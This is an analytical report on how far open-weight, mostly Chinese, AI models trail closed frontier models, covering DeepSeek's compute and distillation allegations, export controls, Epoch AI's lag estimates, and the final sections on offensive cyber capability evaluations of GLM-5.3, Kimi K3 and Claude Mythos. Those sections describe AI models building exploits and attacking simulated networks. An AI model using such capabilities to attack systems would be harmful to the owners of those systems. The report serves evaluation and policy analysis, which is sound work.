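DeepSeek also had many chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 American export rules, and could sell it to China until Washington tightened the rules in October 2023. SemiAnalysis calls this delay the key to how DeepSeek got such a large cluster. V3's final training run needed only 2,048 chips, so smuggling is not needed to explain it. The experiments leading up to that run probably took many more, because AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. Epoch AI notes that Chinese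 developers can also smuggle chips or rent them in foreign data centres, but this does not show how much either contributed to V3.

The most disputed explanation is *distillation*, or training on the outputs of a stronger model. DeepSeek showed how well this can work by using R1's outputs to train smaller Qwen models from Alibaba. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, compared with R1's 71.5%, though the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 34%. Epoch AI calculates that about four billion tokens of output are enough to distil R1 in this way, far fewer than the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3.

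In September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, often through resellers that hid who was asking. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is misleading because it omits the cost of the data obtained this way.

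The advisory makes a weaker case about the original V3 and R1 than about later models. It says DeepSeek distilled 12 American models to train "R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight of them, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after R1. Three of those came out after mid-2025, so the agencies' dates are inconsistent. DeepSeek could have used some of these models for its later updates, but not for the releases that alarmed investors in January 2025. The list also omits o1, the obvious model to copy if DeepSeek wanted to teach R1 to reason.

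That does not clear DeepSeek, because the agencies may know more than they published, and the list includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available in time. Chinese researchers were also collecting o1's answers by then. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

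DeepSeek denied that R1 depended on its rivals' outputs in documents published with the peer-reviewed version of its paper, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson defended training on other models' outputs, known as distillation, as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The spokesperson also accused Washington of seeking a "computing power monopoly". A foreign ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to self-reliance and international cooperation, though she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

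Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific. An American official familiar with the talks told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

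For V3 and R1, the second view fits the evidence better. DeepSeek published a method that explains most of R1's reasoning ability, and its compute figures are consistent with the models it released. Distillation may still have improved V3's answers or saved some work on data. It may also have become more important since then, as American models improved and Chinese companies collected those models' outputs in a more organised way.

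Distillation is a problem for proposals that centre on closed models, even if its contribution is modest, because a developer that keeps its weights secret but sells access to the model also sells outputs that can help a competitor train an open-weight one. The three agencies advised American companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers could also make them worse for honest customers if a company wrongly suspects them.

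### Two readings of what DeepSeek showed about chip controls

On one reading, DeepSeek showed that American chip export controls had failed. A Chinese company had come within months of the frontier with chips designed to be worse than those its competitors used, and the restrictions may even have pushed it to become more efficient. Research on algorithms gives this reading some support. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements in training methods behind Llama 3 and V3 and concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow such progress dramatically. Some of the improvements would have been possible even under a limit of eight H100 chips. Distillation weakens the controls further, because a company can buy answers from an American model that runs on chips the company could not buy.

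On the other reading, V3 was not a fair test of the controls. The early rules had allowed DeepSeek's H800 chips, and a restriction on new purchases takes years to have its full effect because companies keep using the chips they have. Companies with more chips can also adopt DeepSeek's published methods and get more out of them. Epoch AI doubts that copying and distillation together can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. In April 2026, it expected that the gap between Chinese and American models would probably not narrow much over the next two or three years, partly because of the controls. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) has said that the gap may be widening.

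The second reading is more convincing about V3 itself, but it doesn't show that the controls achieve what their supporters want. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. If the controls had been useless, the lag might have shrunk towards zero as Chinese companies gained experience, but it had not. Still, seven months is a short time to prepare for a dangerous capability, and chip controls can lengthen the lead only for models that Chinese developers have yet to train. Barnett also found that the compute needed for the more demanding improvements doubled each year, so the controls may slow Chinese research more in future than they did in 2024.

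## Qwen, Kimi and GLM: how far behind open models were in 2025 and 2026

After R1, the best open-weight models still came from China, but no longer only from DeepSeek. Since July 2025, three other developers have led the field most of the time. Alibaba, the online-retail and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi, and Z.ai, which paid for GLM-130B's computing in 2022 when it was called Zhipu AI, makes GLM.

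Estimates of how far Qwen, Kimi and GLM models trail closed ones range from about three to ten months, depending on the method and the tests. On general tests, their main open-weight releases scored just below closed models that were three to seven months older, and the gap showed no clear trend.

### Three developers and their models

*Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, begins its account with two shocks in late 2022. The US government restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China in October, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. Chinese companies hurried to build their own language models, and open-weight models soon became central to that effort.

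Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024. Its 72-billion-parameter version scored close to GPT-4o on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues reran, and it has about a sixth as many parameters as Llama 3.1-405B. Qwen3 followed in April 2025. In July 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Since November 2025, it has released a better Kimi model roughly every three months: K2 Thinking, K2.5, K2.6 and, in July 2026, K3.

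Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019. It released GLM-4.5 in the summer of 2025, GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 by August. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. According to CAISI, Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, but by mid-July 2026 investors valued the company at $65 billion.

These models are also more useful than R1 was. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and office tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly.

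### How Epoch AI calculates the lag

Epoch AI publishes both its method and its data, so anyone can check its estimates. They rest on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses a statistical model from the *Rosetta Stone* paper by Ho and colleagues:

expected score on a benchmark = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers jointly from a large table of results, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models were tested on both models' benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which puts GPT-4 at about 126.

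Epoch AI estimated the average lag from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by measuring how far behind the best available open-weight model was on each day. It used the generous 5% rule described at the start, under which an open-weight model has caught up with an earlier record-holder if it scores higher in at least 5% of random resamples of the benchmark results. Epoch AI counts the lag from that record-holder's last day in the lead.

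An open-weight model could score below a closed one in 950 of 1,000 resamples and still count as its equal. Statisticians often use a 5% threshold to decide whether a difference is real, but failing to find a difference does not show that two models are equally good. The rule also tends to give a shorter lag when the evidence is weaker, because a model with few test results has a very uncertain score and can more easily outscore the closed model in 5% of the resamples.

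Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows how much the rule matters. It scores 151.6 in the data behind the May estimate. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with 153.5. GPT-5 Pro, which held the record before Gemini 3 Pro, scores 150.2. By point estimates, K2.6 was therefore five months behind at release.

But K2.6's score is uncertain, with an interval from 148 to 159, so it may well count as level with Gemini 3 Pro under the 5% rule. In that case the lag is counted from 10 December, Gemini's last day as the best model, and falls to 4.3 months. If K2.6 also counts as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scores 154.2 and was the best model until early February, the lag is 2.5 months.

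The measured lag also depends on the day it is measured, because it grows until someone releases a better open-weight model. Point estimates put it at 9.3 months on 26 January 2026 and 5.7 months the next day, when Moonshot released Kimi K2.5. It climbed back to 8.4 months by 19 April, then fell to 5.1 months with the release of Kimi K2.6.

The gap between open and closed models averaged 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) over the period, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, closed models take about seven months to gain 8 points. This is closer to the six-month lag Epoch AI gets from point estimates than to its headline figure of four months.

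The earlier estimate of three months covers January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI calculated 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) and a gap of 7 points (interval 0 to 14). It averaged over levels of capability instead of days, and counted statistically insignificant differences as ties, so DeepSeek-V2 counted as having caught up with GPT-4 despite scoring a point lower. The increase from three months to four is therefore not good evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind.

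The gap in points has changed much less than the lag in months. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by only about 6 points a year, so a 7-point gap represented about 14 months of progress, compared with six months at today's speed. This probably explains a large part of why the lag has shortened from about a year in 2024. Open-weight models only had to stay the same number of points behind while the frontier sped up, which is still impressive for companies with much less computing power.

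### The lag at each release

The next table uses scores that Epoch AI published on 1 September 2026. The last two columns are this report's own calculations from Epoch AI's scores and release dates. They use point estimates and do not apply the 5% rule.

| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | First closed model with a higher score | Lag at release | Gap to the best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
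| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 129.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 months | 7.6 points |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 139.6 | o1 | 4.4 months | 7.4 points |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 140.6 | o1 | 6.8 months | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3 | 3.3 months | 2.7 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 6.7 months | 4.2 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 months | 6.9 points |
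| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1 months | 7.6 points |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0 months | 10.5 points |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 months | 5.2 points |

Over almost two years, the lag at release stayed between three and seven months, and the table does not show that closed models were pulling away or that the gap was about to disappear. In mid-June 2026, GLM-5.2 had the widest gap in the table and, taken alone, suggested a growing lead for closed models. Kimi K3 halved the gap a month later, and Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the firm AiEnsured, then told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that "soon there won't be a gap at all".

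Even these figures are less precise than they look. Kimi K3's score has a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a lag on release of 7.2 months at the low end and 2.8 at the high end.

Epoch AI also revises old scores as new results arrive. Between May and September, its score for Meta's Muse Spark fell from 155.1 to 152.6, a change equal to about two months of progress at the frontier. A difference of a month or two between estimates is therefore not very meaningful.

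### Why private tests find a longer lag

The analysis of 17 benchmarks by WeirdML's makers finds a longer lag than Epoch AI does, partly because it doesn't count near misses when measuring how long open-weight models take to cross each score threshold. It is therefore fairer to compare its results with Epoch AI's stricter figure of six months. The lag it finds on public benchmarks, four to six months, is about the same as that figure or slightly lower. The lag on private benchmarks is eight to ten months, which suggests that unpublished questions add about four months.

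That estimate rests on about 110 crossings, and the method has weaknesses. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to cross a threshold early by luck. The researchers also relied on Claude Opus 4.7 for most judgements about when a missing model made a crossing unreliable, though they overruled it in several cases.

CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 and found it level overall with GPT-5.2, a model six months older. CAISI scores models on a scale similar to the ECI, on which an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. The overall score averages very different results on individual tests, shown here as percentages.

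| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
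| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |

The mathematics tests barely measure the gap, because every model scores close to the maximum. CAISI also ran these tests with a special prompt that Z.ai supplied, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

PortBench is the only private test in the table. In it, CAISI gives a model a working command-line program, asks it to rewrite the program in another language, and runs hidden tests on the result. GPT-5.5's odds of passing a hidden test were about five times GLM-5.2's. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing bugs in well-known software, GPT-5.5's odds were only 1.4 times GLM-5.2's.

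Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's programming ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were then two months old and less than three weeks old. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, released in February, on a software test CAISI had created. Z.ai's description implied a lag less than half as long as the one on that test.

However, PortBench is only one private test, so it cannot show that GLM-5.2's public scores come from tuning. It is also a longer and less familiar task than most. Even the best closed models vary a lot from one software test to another. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did much worse than GPT-5.5 on PortBench but better on SWE-Bench Verified. The same pattern appears across eight private benchmarks from several organisations, covering many subjects, which is stronger evidence than PortBench alone.

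An Epoch AI test that few developers are likely to have trained their models for gives a result in between. It measures how well models reason about 60 photographs of people's progress in assembling three pieces of IKEA furniture. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months and that open-weight models trailed by about seven months. In October, its separate index of cyber capabilities showed a lag of six to seven months.

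In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones, because they want to appear always close behind the best closed models. But he thinks it would be naive to attribute their success to tuning alone. He finds the models strong in use, though less robust, especially in long sessions. They do badly on a few unusual tests, such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, and unexpectedly well on many others.

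Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark without cheating. They now train models by reinforcement learning in *environments*, simulated workplaces where software can check whether the model has finished a task. A company can build environments that closely resemble the benchmark without using its questions. The model gets better at that kind of task, but its score then overstates its ability at other work. Closed developers do this too, but they have more paying business customers and can learn from their needs.

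The lag measured on private benchmarks is probably the better guide for policy, because a criminal who downloads a model wants it to do a new task, not answer a published question. A government that relied on public benchmarks would think it had less time than it did. That is the safer mistake when preparing defences, but it could do harm if the government restricted useful models because it overestimated what they could do.

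### What users choose

Another way to compare models is to ask the people who use them. On Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two anonymous models side by side and vote for the better one. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, explains that the site borrows its rating system from chess. Every model starts at 1,000 points, and a win against a stronger model earns more than a win against a weaker one. The difference in ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other:

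chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

A 100-point lead on Arena means that users are expected to prefer the stronger model 64% of the time. Models cannot memorise the questions in advance because users write their own, but developers can train them to give answers that voters like. In July 2026, Kimi K3 topped Arena's programming ranking, according to NDTV. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that it also rivalled the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks.

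Cloutier and colleagues got a similar result from their own tests of programming, web research and customer service. They wrote that Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out five weeks before K3. They still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it and partly because they do not think benchmarks represent real work very well. On Epoch AI's index, K3 is five points below Fable 5.

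Many businesses do not need the best model. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models were fast and capable enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less than frontier AI. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, alone processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's developer interface handled at the end of March.

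Once a model is good enough for these customers, they have little reason to care how far ahead the frontier is. Open-weight models can therefore be very widely used while lagging by six months.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

Every lag given so far counts from the day a company released a closed model. But companies finish training models earlier and may use them internally for months before anyone outside can test them. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. For Claude Fable 5, they assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos, a closely related model, in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Fable's release.

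If that assumption is right, an open-weight model that matched Fable 5 four months after its release would be almost eight months behind Anthropic's researchers. Open-weight developers also test their models before release, though probably for less time.

Counting the delay before each closed model's release would raise the estimated lag, but it would not necessarily reverse the trend. Fable 5's delay was only about half as long as GPT-4's. If other closed models followed the same pattern, the true lag has shrunk by more than the lag measured from release dates.

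Including an unreleased model also changes the estimated gap more in some subjects than in others. Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview scored only two points higher than GPT-5.5 on PortBench, so leaving it out would hardly have changed the estimate for software. Including it made a much larger difference in cybersecurity.

### Developers that stopped publishing their best models

Several companies that built their reputation on open weights have kept their best recent models closed.

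Meta made the clearest reversal when it released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. Twelve days later, Moonshot published the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which scores 1.6 points lower on the September index. Meta's decision therefore kept the weights of a slightly better model from the public, but it barely delayed the release of an open model with similar capability.

Alibaba has sold some models only as a service since at least January 2025, when it released Qwen2.5-Max. At first these closed models had little or no lead over its open ones. Qwen3-Max, its closed flagship from September 2025, scored no higher on the index than a Qwen model whose weights Alibaba had published in July. By 2026 the closed models were clearly better. Qwen3.7-Max, released as a service in May 2026, scores 153.6, while the small Qwen 3.6 model whose weights Alibaba published in April scores 145.0.

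The effect on the lag was still modest, because other companies' open-weight releases had made up for most of the difference. When Qwen3.7-Max came out, the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, which was six months behind the frontier by point estimates. If Alibaba had published Qwen3.7-Max's weights, the lag would have been 5.3 months.

Z.ai has continued to publish its main models, including GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Some other developers have loosened or tightened their licences. Epoch AI classes Moonshot's K2 as open with restrictions on use, and K2.5 and K2.6 as unrestricted. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, published its M2.5 model without restrictions in February 2026, but allowed only non-commercial use of M2.7 in March.

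So far, enough companies have published strong models that it hasn't mattered much when any one of them stopped. But the group is small, and all its leading members are now Chinese. Epoch AI found that every model to reach the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, so the lag between open and closed models is now nearly the same as the lag between Chinese and American ones. These companies' own investors may press them to stop publishing. Z.ai's market value in July was more than 600 times its 2025 revenue, and selling access to a model is harder when any hosting company can offer the same one.

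### Whether the gap will last

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open-weight models are catching up faster each time. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match an early closed model from each. It took about 17 months for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months for o1-preview and 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5, which they describe as a halving with each era.

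Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and these three depend on which closed models Cloutier and colleagues chose. The 17 months are only an upper limit. GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on their tests for the latest era, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. If GPT-5.2 replaces Opus 4.5 as the starting point, the time fell by less than a third between the second and third eras. The method also measures how long open-weight models took to match the first leading model of an era, and by then closed developers had released better ones.

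Their account of the mechanism is more persuasive than the trend. A leading company develops a new kind of training and jumps ahead. Others, helped by distillation, work out what it did and close most of the gap before the next jump. This cycle, which Tunguz also describes, would explain why the lag keeps rising and falling within a range without disappearing.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI bases its case for a lasting gap on computing power. It argues that the main lesson of the past decade is that more compute makes better models, and Chinese and open-weight developers have far less of it. Anthropic has a tenfold advantage, and OpenAI's is even larger. A shortage of compute slows the final training and also limits how many experiments a company can run, which slows the search for better methods.

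The record so far suggests that a compute disadvantage delays open models, but by less than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and guesses that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as much. With a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, the rough lag formula gives a wait of 16 months for an 11-fold disadvantage. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months. The formula also overestimated the wait for R1.

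Lambert also expects open-weight models to be in "perpetual catch-up", but his reason is data. He says the areas developers compete on change every 12 to 18 months. After ChatGPT's release, they competed on conversation, simple mathematics and short programs, and then on complex programming and command-line work. Closed developers are now moving into accounting, law, healthcare and other specialist work. Public websites hold huge amounts of code for models to learn from, but much less of the material needed for these professions, where it is also harder to check whether a model has done the work well.

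Lambert also describes how followers have kept up. The leading American companies pay very large sums for new training environments and datasets, which the suppliers later sell to other developers, often Chinese, at a steep discount. He thinks people who explain Chinese progress mainly by distillation overlook this market. The market also suggests a source of delay unrelated to chips, since followers have to wait for the discount until the leading companies have paid the higher price.

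This argument predicts a longer lag in new kinds of professional work, where Lambert admits there is very little evidence. It also depends on OpenAI and Anthropic's need to stay clearly better at something customers will pay for, because those customers will otherwise switch to cheaper open-weight models. If programming ability levels off, the two companies will have to find other subjects to lead in.

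Open-weight models were only about seven months behind on Epoch AI's furniture test, which is some evidence against a much longer lag in unfamiliar subjects. But judging photographs of a half-built cabinet is a small task with clear answers, while preparing a company's accounts or planning a patient's treatment takes many steps and often specialist software. scaling01 writes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a model can catch up in programming while remaining behind in other subjects or overall. The average lag may therefore stay near six months while the lag in a particular dangerous skill is much shorter or longer, so a regulator would have to measure that skill directly.

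## Offensive cyber capability: GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 against Claude Mythos

Researchers have measured the open-weight lag separately for the ability to break into computer systems. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public so that selected defenders could use it first. This safety decision depended on the lag, because the defenders' head start would last until someone published an open-weight model that could do similar work.

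Mythos Preview's lead over open-weight models lasted between five and eight months. GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published around the end of August, came close to Mythos Preview at turning software flaws into working attacks. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos Preview's successor on several simulated networks. By then defenders had found thousands of flaws, but software maintainers had recorded fixes for only a small share of them.

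### Why Anthropic held the model back

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is code that uses it. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected other models to gain this ability, so it gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through its Project Glasswing programme. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

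Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence two months after the announcement. Ho found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but thought the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The gain in exploitation was both better supported and more dangerous, because attackers need working exploits while defenders mostly need to find the flaws.

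AISI saw a jump similar to Mythos Preview's that month in GPT-5.5, which OpenAI offered to the public with safeguards. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview could therefore keep this level of skill from criminals only as long as OpenAI's safeguards also worked.

Finding a flaw makes people safer only after someone reports it, the maintainer fixes it and ships an update, and users install the update. Glasswing mainly speeds up the finding. If a comparable open-weight model arrives before users have installed the fixes, attackers can run it on their own machines to look for the same flaws, and Anthropic can neither see nor stop them.

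Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, had made the general argument a year earlier in the essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. Like Pilz, Heim and Brown, she expected a dangerous capability to spread as its cost fell. She called the time before that happens an "adaptation buffer" and wanted society to use it to build defences instead of trying to keep the capability scarce permanently.

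Nobody knows how long a buffer will last until it is over, and defenders also have to know that it has begun. Anthropic told them by announcing Mythos Preview. If a company kept such a model secret, most defenders would learn of the capability only when an open-weight version appeared.

### How far behind GLM-5.2 was

AISI published its first estimate of the cyber lag in July 2026. It gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a vulnerability or working out what an unfamiliar program does. Eighteen were easy enough for a technically trained person with little security experience. Another 25 required one to three years of experience, 19 required three to ten years, and eight required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task.

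GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack on The Last Ones, its simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model even when it was released.

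The upper end of AISI's range of four to seven months comes from these networks. AISI considers them weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because there are fewer of them. It can also be unclear whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for one particular step or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that completes one might still fail against a well-defended company.

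Open-weight models were also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

Low prices matter because a model often succeeds at harder tasks when it can work for longer. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which rated models by how long a human would need for the tasks they could handle. GPT-5.3 Codex could handle 3.1-hour tasks with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. An attacker with a cheap open-weight model may be able to make up part of the model's lag by using more tokens on each attempt.

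Lyptus put the open-weight lag at 5.7 months, in the middle of AISI's range. It also found that the length of task the best models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long as the best models could.

As AISI had cautioned, none of this showed when an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview. Ho estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the older trend. If open-weight models had stayed six months behind that trend, they would have needed about 13 months, until May 2027, to match Mythos Preview.

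Kimi K3 made that look plausible. In their joint evaluation that July, UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target. The best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. K3 was a clear improvement on GLM-5.2 after only a month, but still a long way behind Mythos Preview.

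### What Z.ai claimed for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai wanted the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Vetted security partners took part in the tests, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

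The table below compares the scores in Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, with CAISI's measurements from early July. CTF-Archive is a set of hacking puzzles. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench (Z.ai) | ExploitBench (CAISI) | CTF-Archive (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24.4 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32.2 | No score | No score |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4 | No score | No score |
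| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 40.0 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | No score | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | No score | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0 | No score | No score |

Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3 is three points below CAISI's for Mythos Preview. The two organisations ran the test differently, but when both scored the same model, Z.ai's figures were only two or three points higher. GLM-5.3 would therefore probably have scored slightly above 50 in CAISI's version, much closer to Mythos Preview than to any earlier open-weight model.

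Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to vetted organisations in June, was well ahead of both GLM models. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen wrote that in a timed test with 869 tasks, GLM-5.3 built 130 working attacks in six hours and Mythos 5 built 247. Z.ai's model card gives the same scores but names the Anthropic model as Claude Fable 5, the version that Anthropic sells to the public with cyber safeguards. If the safeguards were on during the tests, Mythos 5 may be even further ahead.

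Z.ai's claim to match the frontier rests on CyberGym, which tests how well models find vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's model 83.8%. With 1,507 tasks, each score has a standard error of about one point, so the difference is not statistically significant. Every model in Z.ai's comparison scored between 77% and 85%, including some that were much worse at building exploits, so the test no longer separates strong models well.

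CAISI's results also show that whether a model counts as "Mythos-level" depends on the test. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the hacking puzzles but scored 16 points lower on ExploitBench. An open-weight model could match Mythos Preview at one kind of work months before matching it at another.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which is perhaps the most important fact in the model card. Z.ai more than doubled the ExploitBench score in two months through further training alone, and wrote that cyber capability had developed "faster than we expected". Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June already had the starting point for that training, though few could have paid for it. Tests of an open-weight model on its release day can therefore understate what skilled people will later get it to do.

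### Independent tests of GLM-5.3

On 17 September CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later Anthropic published its own analysis, in which Fasano and colleagues concluded that models as capable as Mythos Preview had "now arrived" outside the control of developers who limit misuse. Abdullahi (2026) describes the result more cautiously in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, and "nears" fits the ExploitBench scores better.

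GLM-5.3 was further behind in other tests. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but still behind the leading models. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which would cause problems for attackers as well as legitimate users.

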